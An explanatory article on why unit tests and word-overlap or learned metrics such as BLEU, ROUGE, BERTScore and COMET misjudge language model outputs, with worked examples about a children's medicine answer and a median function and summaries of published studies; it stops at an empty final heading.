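# Why unit tests and automated text metrics fall short for judging language model outputs

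## What are the ways to judge a model's output?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, including program code, in response to a written request, or prompt. People who build or use these models need to know how good that text is, for example whether this month's version improves on last month's or whether an answer is fit to show a patient. They usually find out through an evaluation. The evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, collects its outputs and puts each one through a grader, a procedure that produces a verdict or a number. A benchmark is a set of tasks together with a grader. Its makers usually publish it so that others can run the same evaluation on other models.

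One example task asks the model to explain whether a certain medicine is safe for children. In this example, the leaflet in the box allows the medicine from the age of six, at half the adult dose, and warns against it for any child with asthma. A second task asks the model to write a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value once the numbers are in order, or the average of the two middle values when the list has an even length.

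### Four graders

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, divides graders into code, models and people. It helps to split code graders into those that compare texts and those that run a program, because the two fail in quite different ways.

Comparison needs a reference, which is a human-written answer or an accepted program. For the medicine question, a pharmacist might write, "Yes, from the age of six, at half the adult dose, but not for a child with asthma." The grader compares the output with one or more references and returns a number for how close they are or, in the strictest version, a yes or no for an exact match. An overlap metric measures closeness by counting the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that the output shares with the reference. The best known are BLEU, a machine translation metric from 2002 that combines n-gram counts with a penalty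 for short outputs, and ROUGE, which comes from summarization. A learned metric uses a neural network to compute the score, so that "kids" and "children" can count as similar. Both kinds of metric rely on an assumption central to the proposal by Papineni, Roukos and colleagues in *BLEU*, that a translation is better the closer it is to a professional's. Both also depend on the quality of the references, and Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, count poor references among the threats to the whole approach.

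A grader can judge code by running it. A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result. For the median function, one test might check that the list 3, 1, 2 gives 2, and another that 4, 1, 3, 2 gives 2.5. The grader runs the model's program against a test suite, the full set of tests used to decide whether to accept it, and returns pass or fail. Benchmarks then report the share of problems solved, or pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, argued for this method partly because human developers already judge code this way, and partly because no comparison with a reference can cover the huge range of programs that do the same job. Relying on these tests means assuming that a program that works on the chosen inputs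 will also work on others, and that the tests require nothing the task left out. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) adds that the method works only on code that runs. It therefore can't be used to grade the medicine answer.

A human grader can do both tasks. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the grader as receiving an output, a set of instructions and a list of permitted responses. The responses may be "yes" and "no" for a single output, or "win", "tie" and "lose" for a comparison of two. Often the grader also gets a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, sometimes with weights. The pharmacist reads the model's answer, sees that it never mentions asthma, and marks it down. A programmer reads the median function and may object that nobody could maintain it. Relying on the pharmacist's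 rating assumes that the pharmacist is competent, pays attention, and reads the instructions as their author meant them. Using one person's rating as *the* rating also assumes that another competent person would have given much the same one.

A model judge is a language model that grades outputs. Its prompt contains roughly the same information a human grader would get, sometimes including a reference. The judge returns text, which the evaluator's software converts into one of the permitted responses. This method assumes that the judge can recognise the quality being graded and that its ratings match those of competent people reasonably well. Anthropic describes model judges as flexible and able to capture nuance, but warns that they can give different verdicts on different runs and need calibration against human graders.

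Evaluators freely combine these methods. For coding tasks, Anthropic says they normally use unit tests to check correctness and a model judge with a rubric to assess the code's overall quality.

### Two kinds of error

A yes-or-no grader can err by accepting a wrong output (a false positive) or rejecting a correct one (a false negative).

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is correct** | Right verdict | False negative: a sound median function fails because the test compares printed text and wants "2.0" where the function prints "2" |
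| **Output is wrong** | False positive: a function that mishandles lists of even length passes because every test list has an odd length | Right verdict |

False negatives of the "2.0" sort happen in practice. Anthropic's guide mentions a benchmark whose grader penalised the answer "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…".

False positives raise a model's score and false negatives lower it, so the two can cancel out. Suppose a model writes 100 functions to compute a median, and 60 are correct. A grader that rejects 10 of the correct functions and accepts 10 of the wrong ones still reports the true success rate of 60 per cent, even though 20 of its verdicts are wrong. One in six of the functions it accepts is broken.

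Reducing false positives often increases false negatives, and vice versa. An extra test may catch a bug that the old tests missed, but it may also reject a correct program over a detail the task never specified. Graders that return a number have the same problem. Someone has to pick a cut-off before a closeness score of 0.4 counts as a pass or a fail, and raising the cut-off reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

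### One answer, many answers, no agreed answer

The table presupposes that every output is either correct or wrong. How far that holds depends on the task.

Some tasks have one checkable answer. Anthropic's example is a company's third-quarter revenue, where an exact match will do, give or take the formatting.

Other tasks have many correct answers. Papineni and colleagues pointed out that a sentence typically has many "perfect" translations, which differ in their words or in the order of the same words. Similarly, a median function can sort the list and pick out the middle or call a ready-made routine from Python's standard library, and both versions are right. Correctness can still be objective in such tasks. Anthropic's criterion for a good task is that two experts, working separately, would reach the same pass-or-fail verdict, and a precise request for a median function can meet it even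 though programmers may write the function differently.

On some rating tasks, competent people disagree about quality even after looking carefully. Guerdan and colleagues call these tasks indeterminate and regard them as very common. Raters may reasonably differ over whether a long answer is more helpful than a short one, or whether a remark is toxic when that depends on the culture it appears in. The question format can also hide uncertainty. If a rater finds both "yes" and "no" defensible but may tick only one, the recorded answer looks like a firm opinion. The standard procedure then merges several people's ratings into a single "gold label" per item, which removes their disagreement from the data. Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters tick every response they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option.

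Real tasks don't fit neatly into one category. The medicine question has a checkable core (six years, half the dose, no asthma) and many acceptable wordings. Two good pharmacists might also disagree about parts of the answer, such as whether it should send every parent to a doctor first. Even the median task is partly open, because the request doesn't cover empty lists, and raising an error and returning nothing are both defensible.

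### Single outputs and whole systems

When a grader returns numbers, researchers usually check whether the numbers rise and fall with human ratings. The two common ways to calculate this correlation can give very different impressions of the same metric.

Suppose that m systems (models, or products built around them) each answer the same n questions, and that people and a metric both score every answer. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) has the standard definitions. For item-level agreement, take one question at a time. Correlate the human scores of the m answers, X<sub>i</sub>, with their metric scores, Y<sub>i</sub>, and then average over the questions:

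$$r_{\text{item}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C(X_i, Y_i)$$

Here C is a correlation, a number that runs from 1 (the two sets of scores rise and fall together) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (they move in opposite directions). For system-level agreement, average first. Each system gets one mean human score and one mean metric score, and a single correlation compares the two lists of means:

$$r_{\text{sys}} = C(\bar{X}, \bar{Y})$$

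Item-level figures need a little care because researchers group outputs in different ways. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) mentions schemes that group by question, group by system, or pool everything.

A metric can do well at the system level and badly at the item level because averaging cancels errors. Papineni and colleagues acknowledged this, summarizing it as "quantity leads to quality". A system that writes "East Asian economy" unfairly loses points if every reference reads "economy of East Asia", but all systems lose points this way on some sentences, so the errors should roughly even out over a whole test set.

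A hypothetical example shows how much averaging over many questions helps. Suppose a metric misses the human score of a single answer by about 20 points out of 100, too high as often as too low, and system A is truly 5 points better than system B on every question. If the errors follow a bell curve, the metric puts A ahead on a single question only about 57 per cent of the time. Over 400 questions, the metric is no more accurate on each answer, but the error in each system's average shrinks by the square root of 400, from 20 points to 1, so the metric ranks the two systems correctly more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

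All this depends on the errors being random. If B writes in the same terse style as the references and the metric gives it 8 undeserved points for style on every question, B comes out 3 points ahead, and using 40,000 questions would only make the wrong result look more certain. Gao and colleagues make the general point that an estimate from automatic scores alone has a small variance, because there are so many scores, but is biased, because the metric generally is.

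The kind of agreement that matters depends on how the metric is used. Somebody choosing between two models can use a metric that is reliable only on average, but a hospital that wants to block bad answers before parents read them needs one that is reliable for each answer. Guerdan and colleagues make a similar distinction for model judges, between filtering individual outputs and estimating what share of all outputs has some property.

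### What a score stands for

A score stands in for a quality that someone cares about, and it might be a poor measure of that quality even if the grader made no errors. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric, and then examines the claim that the benchmark's makers base on the results. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Construct validity is the degree to which the score is evidence for claims about the phenomenon.

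For the medicine question, the phenomenon might be whether a model gives parents safe advice, and the task might be 500 tidy questions that each include the drug's name and the child's age. A model could answer every question correctly, be graded accurately and still be unsafe, because real parents misspell the drug and forget to mention the age. A score can also depend on things the benchmark wasn't meant to measure. Bean and colleagues found that about a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed require a particular output format. Producing that format can itself be hard for a model, so some of the lost marks may be for formatting. A high score may also partly reflect contamination, the presence of the benchmark's problems or solutions in the model's training data.

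A metric that agrees with human graders can replace them on the same tasks with the same instructions, but it may still miss problems the graders weren't asked to look for. If the instructions asked only whether an answer reads well, a metric that agrees perfectly with the graders is a good measure of readability, but an answer it scores highly may still lack the asthma warning.

### Why cheap scores spread

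Papineni and colleagues complained that human evaluation could take weeks or months, while developers were changing their translation systems daily. That work also couldn't be reused, because ratings of last month's translations don't help in judging this month's. Once reference translations exist, they can be used to score each new version with almost no extra work, and the same is true of a test suite.

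Automated scores are also repeatable, at least when the grader is a fixed piece of code, because the same output always gets the same score. Results can therefore be compared across papers that use the same set-up. The set-up matters because, as Papineni and colleagues warned when they introduced BLEU, its scores rise with the number of references per sentence. There is also a statistical argument for automated scores. Human ratings are so expensive that studies collect few of them, and Gao and colleagues note that the resulting comparisons often lack the power to tell two systems apart.

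Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from major conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 81 per cent used exact matching for at least part of the score, and 41 per cent used nothing else. Model judges appeared in 17 per cent and human ratings in 13 per cent. The share using model judges is probably higher now.

Ease of scoring affects the choice of task as well as the choice of grader. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, warns in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that automating an evaluation pushes evaluators towards tasks a machine can easily score. The median function is easy to put in a benchmark, but the medicine question is harder to include, and an evaluator in a hurry may reduce it to "From what age is this medicine safe?". The Network wants evaluators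 to treat automation as an explicit design decision and to check automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

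## Why does word overlap misjudge open-ended text?

Overlap metrics require the least computation of any automatic graders for text that can't be run as a program. They only count matching words, so anyone can calculate a score by hand and see which words contributed to it, which also makes the metrics' mistakes easy to trace.

The example in this section is a second, stronger medicine that is unsuitable for children of any age, according to its leaflet. The pharmacist's reference is "the medicine is not safe for children".

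### How to calculate BLEU

BLEU starts from precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Suppose a model gives the false answer "the medicine is safe for children". All six words (unigrams) occur in the reference, so the unigram precision p<sub>1</sub> is 6/6, or 1. Four of the five pairs of neighbouring words (bigrams) also occur in the reference, so the bigram precision p<sub>2</sub> is 4/5, or 0.8. Only "is safe" doesn't match, because the reference has "not" between those two words.

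BLEU clips these counts, which means that an n-gram earns credit only as often as it occurs in the reference. Without clipping, the answer "children children children" would have a perfect unigram precision. With it, only one of the three words counts. If h(g) is the number of times the n-gram g occurs in the output and m(g) the number of times it occurs in the reference, then

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(h(g),\, m(g)\big)}{\sum_{g} h(g)}$$

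where the sums run over all n-grams of length n in the output. With several references, m(g) is the highest count in any one of them.

The next step combines the precisions for different lengths in a geometric mean, by multiplying them and taking the root. With unigrams and bigrams, the false answer's mean is √(1 × 0.8), or about 0.89. Because the precisions are multiplied, a zero at any length makes the whole score zero.

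Precision alone would favour fragments. The two-word answer "for children" matches the reference perfectly as far as it goes. BLEU therefore multiplies the mean by a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the length of the output, c, and the length of the reference, r:

$$BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases} \qquad \text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \ln p_n\right)$$

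The weights w<sub>n</sub> are normally equal, so the second factor is the geometric mean. "For children" gets a penalty of about 0.08. The false answer gets a milder penalty of 0.85 because it is only one word shorter than the reference. Its bigram BLEU is 0.85 × 0.89, or about 0.76 out of 1.

Standard BLEU counts matching runs of up to four words (N = 4). Papineni and colleagues designed it for whole test sets, so it adds up the matches over all sentences before dividing. On a single short sentence, it often gives a score of 0 because no run of four words matches the reference. The false answer would score 0 for this reason, the same as an answer on an unrelated topic. People who want BLEU scores for single sentences therefore use shorter n-grams, as in this example, or "smoothing", which replaces the zeros with small positive numbers.

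### How ROUGE differs

Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004 to evaluate summaries, where it matters how much the output leaves out. ROUGE-N is therefore based on recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the output. Researchers now often report F1, which combines recall R and precision P as 2PR/(P + R). The false answer has six words, all of which match words in the seven-word reference, so R is 6/7, P is 1 and the ROUGE-1 F1 is about 0.92.

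ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence instead of n-grams. This is the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. The false answer leaves out only "not", so all six of its words match and ROUGE-L also gives 0.92.

Suppose another model answers, "kids should not take this drug." This is correct but shares only the word "not" with the reference. Its bigram BLEU is 0 and its ROUGE-1 F1 is about 0.15. The table adds three more answers, with scores that ignore capitals and punctuation.

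| Answer | Correct? | Bigram BLEU | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the medicine is safe for children | No | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| safe for children the medicine is | No | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| kids should not take this drug | Yes | 0 | 0.15 |
| the medicine is not safe for kids | Yes | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| no, the medicine is not safe for children, so ask your doctor about an alternative | Yes | 0.45 | 0.64 |

If a hospital used ROUGE-1 to filter answers, any cut-off low enough to accept one of the correct answers would also accept both false ones. Bigram BLEU does slightly better. A cut-off of 0.8 would accept the near-copy ending in "kids" and reject the false answers, but it would also reject the other two correct answers.

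### Many valid answers

Word overlap measures how close an output is to one particular acceptable answer. The more freedom a task allows, the less this closeness has to do with quality, and conversation allows a great deal of freedom. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which someone suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply turns the idea down and proposes something active, while the model's reply agrees and mentions a film about Turing. Both replies are sensible, but the model's gets a BLEU score of 0. Even a perfect synonym detector wouldn't help, because the two replies mean different things.

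Collecting more references helps with wording. If the pharmacist also writes "kids must not take this drug", the third answer in the table gets a respectable score. But somebody has to write the extra references, and they never cover every acceptable answer. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006), pointed out that BLEU handles a synonym only if one of the references happens to contain it. They also found that extra references let an output pick up matches from several of them at once. A translation that contains both "carry" and "take" for a single word in the original can get credit for both.

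### Equal weight for trivial and decisive words

ROUGE-1 gives "not" the same weight as "the" in the reference. Leaving out "not" reverses the advice but loses one match in seven, for a score of 0.92. Replacing "children" with "kids" changes nothing important, yet the score is lower, at 0.86, because the new word also reduces precision. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) make the general point in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* that a small number of n-grams carry most of a text's meaning, while overlap metrics weigh all n-grams equally.

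Real translations show the same thing. Callison-Burch and colleagues give the example of a news item about an Iranian minister, Kharazi, who was going to boycott a conference. One system produced a garbled sentence about "Kharazi's statements to the conference" that didn't mention a boycott. Another wrote that the minister "will not attend", which is right but doesn't match "would boycott" in the reference. The garbled sentence matched slightly more words (27 against 24) and word pairs (20 against 19), but two judges gave it 3 and 2 out of 5 for how much of the meaning it preserved, and gave the other sentence 5 and 4.

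BLEU also does little to check word order. The second answer in the table is the first one split between "is" and "safe", the only bigram that didn't match, with the two halves swapped. No matching bigram is lost, so the bigram BLEU stays the same, although ROUGE-L falls from 0.92 to 0.46. If an output has k words and b matching bigrams, there are at least (k − b)! ways to reorder its pieces without losing a match. For an 18-word translation with 10 matching bigrams, that is 8!, or 40,320 versions, nearly all of them nonsense. For some translations in a 2005 competition, the number was above 10<sup>73</sup>. These scrambled sentences are artificial, as Callison-Burch and colleagues acknowledge, and no modern language model would write them, but they show that very different sentences can get the same BLEU score.

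An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that trivial words and punctuation can account for much of a metric's apparent success. On replies to Twitter messages, bigram BLEU had a correlation of 0.39 with human ratings, the highest of any metric they tried. When they removed punctuation and stopwords (very common words such as "the"), the correlation fell to 0.13. Both figures are rough because there were only 100 replies, but removing punctuation and stopwords should have had little effect on a metric that measured content.

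### Length and tokenisation

The last answer in the table repeats the reference word for word and adds some useful advice. It scores lower than the false answer because its eight extra words reduce precision. It would get full marks under ROUGE's original recall version, but so would any answer that includes every word of the reference, however long. BLEU penalises extra words through precision and missing ones through the brevity penalty, so the safest answer is the same length as the reference.

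Human ratings depend much less than BLEU scores on how close a reply's length is to the reference's. Liu and colleagues split their Twitter replies into those within about six words of the reference's length and those further away. Unigram BLEU averaged 0.17 in the closer group and 0.10 in the other, a statistically significant difference. Human ratings averaged 2.66 and 2.57, a difference that could be due to chance.

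Overlap scores also depend on tokenisation, the rules for cutting text into the units to be counted. Suppose a model answers "The medicine is not safe for children." and the software splits only at spaces. "The" then doesn't match the reference's "the", and "children." doesn't match "children". The ROUGE-1 score of an answer with the same words as the reference drops to 0.71, below the false answer's 0.92. Good software handles this case, but packages have different rules, so two teams can report different BLEU scores for the same output. Some languages make the problem harder. Arabic attaches the word for "the" to the noun, so "book" and "the book" are different tokens and don't match, even though the difference is as trivial as in English.

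### References that are worse than the output

This discussion has so far assumed that the reference is a good answer. If it is poor, word overlap measures how close an output is to a poor answer, and the consequences depend on how good the model is.

If quality were a single scale and the reference sat at 70 out of 100, a model that improved from 50 to 60 would move towards the reference and score higher, while a model that improved from 80 to 90 would move away from it and score lower. In 2002 Papineni and colleagues could reasonably assume that professionals translated better than any machine. That assumption fails for any task where models outperform the people who wrote the references, or where those people wrote them in a hurry.

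News summaries were an early case. Oliva and colleagues describe two studies of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In 2022, Goyal, Li and Durrett found that people preferred GPT-3's summaries, but that reference-based metrics correlated inversely with those preferences. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues replaced the reference summaries in well-known news datasets with new ones by freelance writers. ROUGE-L then agreed better with people's ratings of faithfulness (whether a summary stays true to the article). Because ROUGE-L itself had not changed, this is strong evidence that its agreement with people depends on the references.

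Random error can explain only part of why metrics do worse on strong models. When all the systems in a comparison are good, the differences between them are small, and random errors in the metric can hide them. Oliva and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which the correlations between translation metrics and human judgments weakened among the top systems. But random error can only pull a correlation towards zero, and with GPT-3 the correlation turned negative. That requires a systematic error that lowers the scores of good outputs, which a weak reference causes.

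The medicine example shows the same effect on a small scale. The pharmacist's reference gives no alternative to the medicine, so a model that suggests asking a doctor for one has written a better answer, but it loses points for every extra word. Once a model writes better than the references, it would have to lower the quality of its answers to get a perfect score.

### A short history of the doubts

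In the 2005 round of an annual American evaluation of machine translation, human judges ranked one of the Arabic–English entries first and BLEU ranked it sixth. Callison-Burch and colleagues analysed that entry and six others to find out why. English speakers who knew no Arabic had helped produce the entry the judges ranked first, by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. The other six were fully automatic and technically similar, and developers had tuned most of them for high BLEU scores. Among those six, BLEU accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in the judges' ratings of adequacy, or how much of the meaning a translation preserved. When the human-edited entry was included, the figure fell to 14 per cent.

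One odd entry is weak evidence, so a second test compared Systran, a commercial French–English system built on hand-written rules, with a statistical system. The statistical system was deliberately weakened by training it on a sixty-fourth of the available data, so that its BLEU score was only just above Systran's. Three judges then rated 300 sentences from each system, and they found Systran far better than its BLEU score implied. A larger test set wouldn't have corrected this bias.

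Ten years later Liu and colleagues found that the metrics did even worse on dialogue. They collected five systems' replies to Twitter conversations and to technical help chats about the Ubuntu operating system. Some systems retrieved existing sentences and others wrote new ones. On Twitter, ROUGE's correlation with human ratings was about 0.1 and not statistically significant. On the Ubuntu chats, no metric correlated significantly with human ratings. Inconsistent judging doesn't explain these results, because when the researchers divided the judges at random into two groups, the groups' ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.95 on both datasets.

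In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018), Reiter gathered 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. Reiter compared BLEU to a surrogate endpoint in medicine, such as judging an AIDS drug by the amount of virus in patients' blood instead of by how long they live. The review used a German health institute's thresholds, which count a correlation of 0.85 or more as high and 0.70 to 0.85 as medium. Most correlations for whole translation systems were medium or high. Correlations were poor for single translations and for other kinds of generated text, whether BLEU was used to score systems or single texts.

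The correlations were also unstable. Across ten rounds of the same annual translation competition, on the same kind of news text, they ranged from 0.12 to 0.90 for German to English and from −0.43 to 0.83 for English to German. A high correlation in one study was therefore weak evidence that the next study would find one too. Only one of the papers compared system-level BLEU scores with how well people could do a task using the text, and all of its correlations were low or negative. Reiter concluded that BLEU suits developers of translation systems who want to weed out bad ideas quickly, but shouldn't be the main evidence in a scientific paper.

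### Evidence from current language models

Most of those studies predate large language models, which write more fluently and at much greater length than earlier systems. Al-Matham, Darwish and colleagues (2025) provide a newer test in *BALSAM*, a benchmark of 78 tasks in Arabic. They first scored translation with BLEU and everything else with a multi-sentence version of ROUGE-L. They were puzzled to find that SILMA-9B, a fairly small model, ranked first, far ahead of much larger ones such as DeepSeek V3.

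In a sample of the outputs, SILMA-9B gave short answers and the other models gave long ones. For one question, the reference answer was "Paris". SILMA-9B gave just that word, while other models wrote 25 words or more. With ROUGE-1, a 25-word answer that includes "Paris" once has perfect recall, a precision of 1/25 and an F1 of about 0.08. The short references also lower BLEU scores, because an answer of one or two words contains no three- or four-word sequences to match.

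The team then had three people rate the answers of 22 models to 254 questions, about 20 from each category, on a scale from 0 to 3, for a total of 16,764 ratings. By these ratings, SILMA-9B came 18th and DeepSeek V3, which had been 16th by overlap, came 4th. The table gives the correlations between the metrics and the average human rating for some of the 13 categories. "Extracted" means that the team first had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reduce each output to a concise answer.

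| Category | BLEU | ROUGE | ROUGE, extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| Translation | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Program execution | −0.01 | −0.15 | 0.72 |
| Summarization | −0.19 | −0.39 | −0.75 |
| Creative writing | −0.61 | −0.51 | −0.48 |
| Average of all 13 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

The individual figures are imprecise because each category has so few questions. But disagreement among the raters can't explain the low averages, because the average correlation between two raters was 0.75.

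The extracted scores are the most informative because they separate two of the causes. In question answering, padding seems to have caused most of the trouble, and ROUGE agreed with people quite well once it was removed. Summarization and creative writing have no concise answer to extract. The correlation for summaries was already negative and became more negative after extraction. Such tasks have many valid answers, and removing words from an output doesn't make it more like the reference. Al-Matham and colleagues stopped using overlap and now use a model judge for the leaderboard.

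Malin and colleagues cite several studies in which n-gram metrics also agreed poorly with human judgments of whether summaries were factually correct, and note that the metrics are still popular.

### What overlap is still good for

The objections are much weaker when the task allows little variation in the answer. Oliva and colleagues consider overlap metrics suitable for short factual texts. Malin and colleagues note that even an exact match can be the best choice when the only acceptable answers are "yes" and "no". For slightly looser tasks, they describe two simple fixes. One is to keep a list of accepted aliases, so that "kids" and "children" both pass. The other is to require only that the right answer appear somewhere in the output. This rule would have accepted the 25-word answers about Paris, but it would also wrongly accept "It isn't Paris".

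Overlap is also useful for tracking a single system over time. Callison-Burch and colleagues criticized BLEU but still recommended it for tracking broad changes to one system and for comparing systems built in similar ways. A metric's bias about style does little harm when the style stays the same. If the average score of a medicine chatbot drops from 0.40 to 0.15 after a software update, something has changed, perhaps because the program now cuts answers off halfway or replies in the wrong language. The drop doesn't prove that the answers are worse, but it gives the developers a reason to read some of them. Overlap metrics are also best at detecting severe failures. Oliva and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which these metrics identified poor systems fairly well but struggled to tell medium-quality outputs from good ones.

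Overlap scores are also repeatable, provided that researchers report the tokenisation and n-gram length they used.

Word-overlap scores need the most care when they are used for training. Callison-Burch and colleagues accepted BLEU as a target for tuning translation systems, at least until somebody proposed a better one, and it is attractive because it is fast and needs no human ratings. But a system tuned to BLEU can learn superficial features of the references, such as their usual length and common phrases, along with anything that improves its translations. Both can raise its score, so somebody has to read the outputs to find out how much the translations have improved.

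## Do metrics that compare meaning solve the problem?

Learned metrics can match "kids" with "children". BERTScore uses a neural network trained on ordinary text, while COMET and MetricX are also trained on human ratings of translations.

### How BERTScore matches words

BERTScore uses a language model to turn each token (a word or part of a word) into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. Tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. Cosine similarity measures how similar two embeddings are. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

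For each token in the output, BERTScore finds the most similar token in the reference, and the average of these best similarities is the precision. Recall works the other way round, starting from the tokens in the reference. If the output has k tokens with embeddings y<sub>j</sub>, and the reference has l tokens with embeddings x<sub>i</sub>, then

$$P = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \max_{i} \cos(y_j, x_i) \qquad R = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l} \max_{j} \cos(x_i, y_j)$$

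F1 combines the two as it does in ROUGE. CodeBERTScore applies the same method to programs.

The correct answer "kids should not take this drug" earlier had a ROUGE-1 F1 of about 0.15 against the reference "the medicine is not safe for children". Suppose that "kids" and "children" have a similarity of 0.9, as do "drug" and "medicine" and the two uses of "not", and that every other word has a best match of 0.6. With these invented figures, the F1 is about 0.74, which is much higher.

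The false answer, "the medicine is safe for children", still scores higher. If its six words each match their counterparts at 0.95, and the best match for the reference's "not" is 0.6, the F1 is about 0.92. BERTScore fixes the problem with synonyms, but in its usual form it weights every token equally, so a missing "not" lowers the score only slightly. It also still compares the answer with a particular reference, so extra advice with no counterpart there lowers precision.

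### How COMET and MetricX learn from ratings

COMET and MetricX learn from examples how much each kind of error matters to people. Most of the examples come from WMT, an annual machine translation conference that runs competitions and publishes the human ratings. Each example consists of a source text s, a translation t, usually a reference r, and a human score h. Training adjusts the network f to bring its predictions close to the human scores, typically by minimising the average squared error:

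$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(s_i, t_i, r_i) - h_i\big)^2$$

COMET-22, a widely used version, computes separate embeddings for the source, the translation and the reference, and predicts a score from them. Its training data are mainly WMT ratings from 2017 to 2019, according to *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025). A related metric, CometKiwi, compares the translation with the source alone, without a reference.

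Juraska, Domhan and colleagues built Google's MetricX-25 from Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters (*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, 2025). They first trained it on translation scores from 0 to 100, given mostly by non-experts, from WMT rounds between 2015 and 2023. In the second stage they mixed in scores based on professional translators' error annotations, in which a minor error generally counts 1 point and a major error 5. They also added artificial bad translations, such as fluent sentences unrelated to the source, because WMT data contain too few real ones.

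This training can fix the problem with "not" if the examples include similar mistakes and the raters marked them down. Access to the source also makes the metric less dependent on the reference. Lavie and colleagues compared languages where human raters ranked the reference translation first with languages where they ranked it well below the best systems. Agreement with human raters on whole systems was about 15 percentage points lower in the second group for both BLEU and BERTScore, but only 4 points lower for COMET-22.

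However, the metric is limited by its training data. Juraska and colleagues had professional error annotations for only seven language pairs. A metric trained on translations is also not obviously useful for judging answers to the medicine question, which has no source text to compare them with. Someone would first have to collect a large set of rated medical answers.

### A test on questions with no agreed answer

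Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *RECOM*, tested metrics on r/AskReddit, a forum for open-ended questions. They sampled 15,000 questions from the busiest threads of September 2025, after the training data for all the tested models ended. Five open models with 7 to 10 billion parameters answered each question in under 50 words. The team dropped every question that any model refused with a phrase such as "as an AI…", leaving 11,528. The references were people's direct replies, typically 14 per question.

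As a baseline, the team compared each set of replies with a model's answer to a different question. These mismatched answers were the same texts as the real ones, so they had the same length and style but were unrelated to the replies. The team could then check whether each metric separates real answers from mismatched ones, and whether it separates one model from another.

Both checks use Cohen's d, which expresses a difference relative to how much the scores vary. In the paired version, D is the difference between two scores on the same question, and

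$$d = \frac{\text{mean of } D}{\text{standard deviation of } D}$$

By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the differences follow a bell curve, one side scores higher on about 98 per cent of questions when d is 2, but on only 54 per cent when d is 0.1. Statistical significance would be little help here, because with 11,528 questions even trivial differences are significant.

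The table gives the main results in percentages. "Cosine" is the similarity between an embedding of the whole answer and an embedding of the whole reply. MoverScore measures how far the embeddings of one text's words would have to move to match the other's.

| Metric | Five models' averages | Mismatched answers | Largest d between two models | After controlling for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 28.6 to 29.2 | 4.7 | below 0.1 | – |
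| BERTScore precision | 84.8 to 86.7 | 83.5 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| BERTScore F1 | 85.3 to 86.6 | 84.3 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| MoverScore | −2.1 to −0.8 | −6.7 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

Real answers get a BERTScore of 86 per cent, but answers to the wrong question get 84. Cosine similarity separated real answers from mismatched ones far better, with an effect size (d) of about 2, compared with about 0.8 for BERTScore precision. However, it gave all five models nearly the same average.

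BERTScore precision ranked the models almost exactly in order of average answer length, from Qwen2.5 at 12 words to Llama 3.1 at 33. A short answer has fewer words to match, and the team counted only the best-matching reply for each question, so an answer could score well by resembling one short comment. To control for length, they fitted a single line relating score to word count across all the models' answers, then compared the parts of the scores that the line didn't explain. The largest d fell from 0.63 to 0.09.

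Krishnappa and colleagues conclude that metrics that detect relevant content are bad at ranking models, and vice versa. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about length. Nobody had established which of the five models was best, so they may have been about equally good. Three model judges rated the answers to 1,000 of the questions and also found only small differences between the models. MoverScore kept most of its separation between the models after the length control, but without a human ranking we can't tell whether it put them in the right order. The headline figures also use the best-matching reply for BERTScore but the average over all replies for cosine similarity, which could account for part of the contrast between the two metrics.

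The models were small, dated from 2024 and gave short answers, so the exact figures may not carry over to long answers from current models. Scoring higher than mismatched answers is also a weak test. "The medicine is safe for children" clearly answers the right question, so it would pass easily even if it were false. The team acknowledge that they didn't measure whether any metric tracks answer quality, which would require human ratings.

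### Translation, the strongest case

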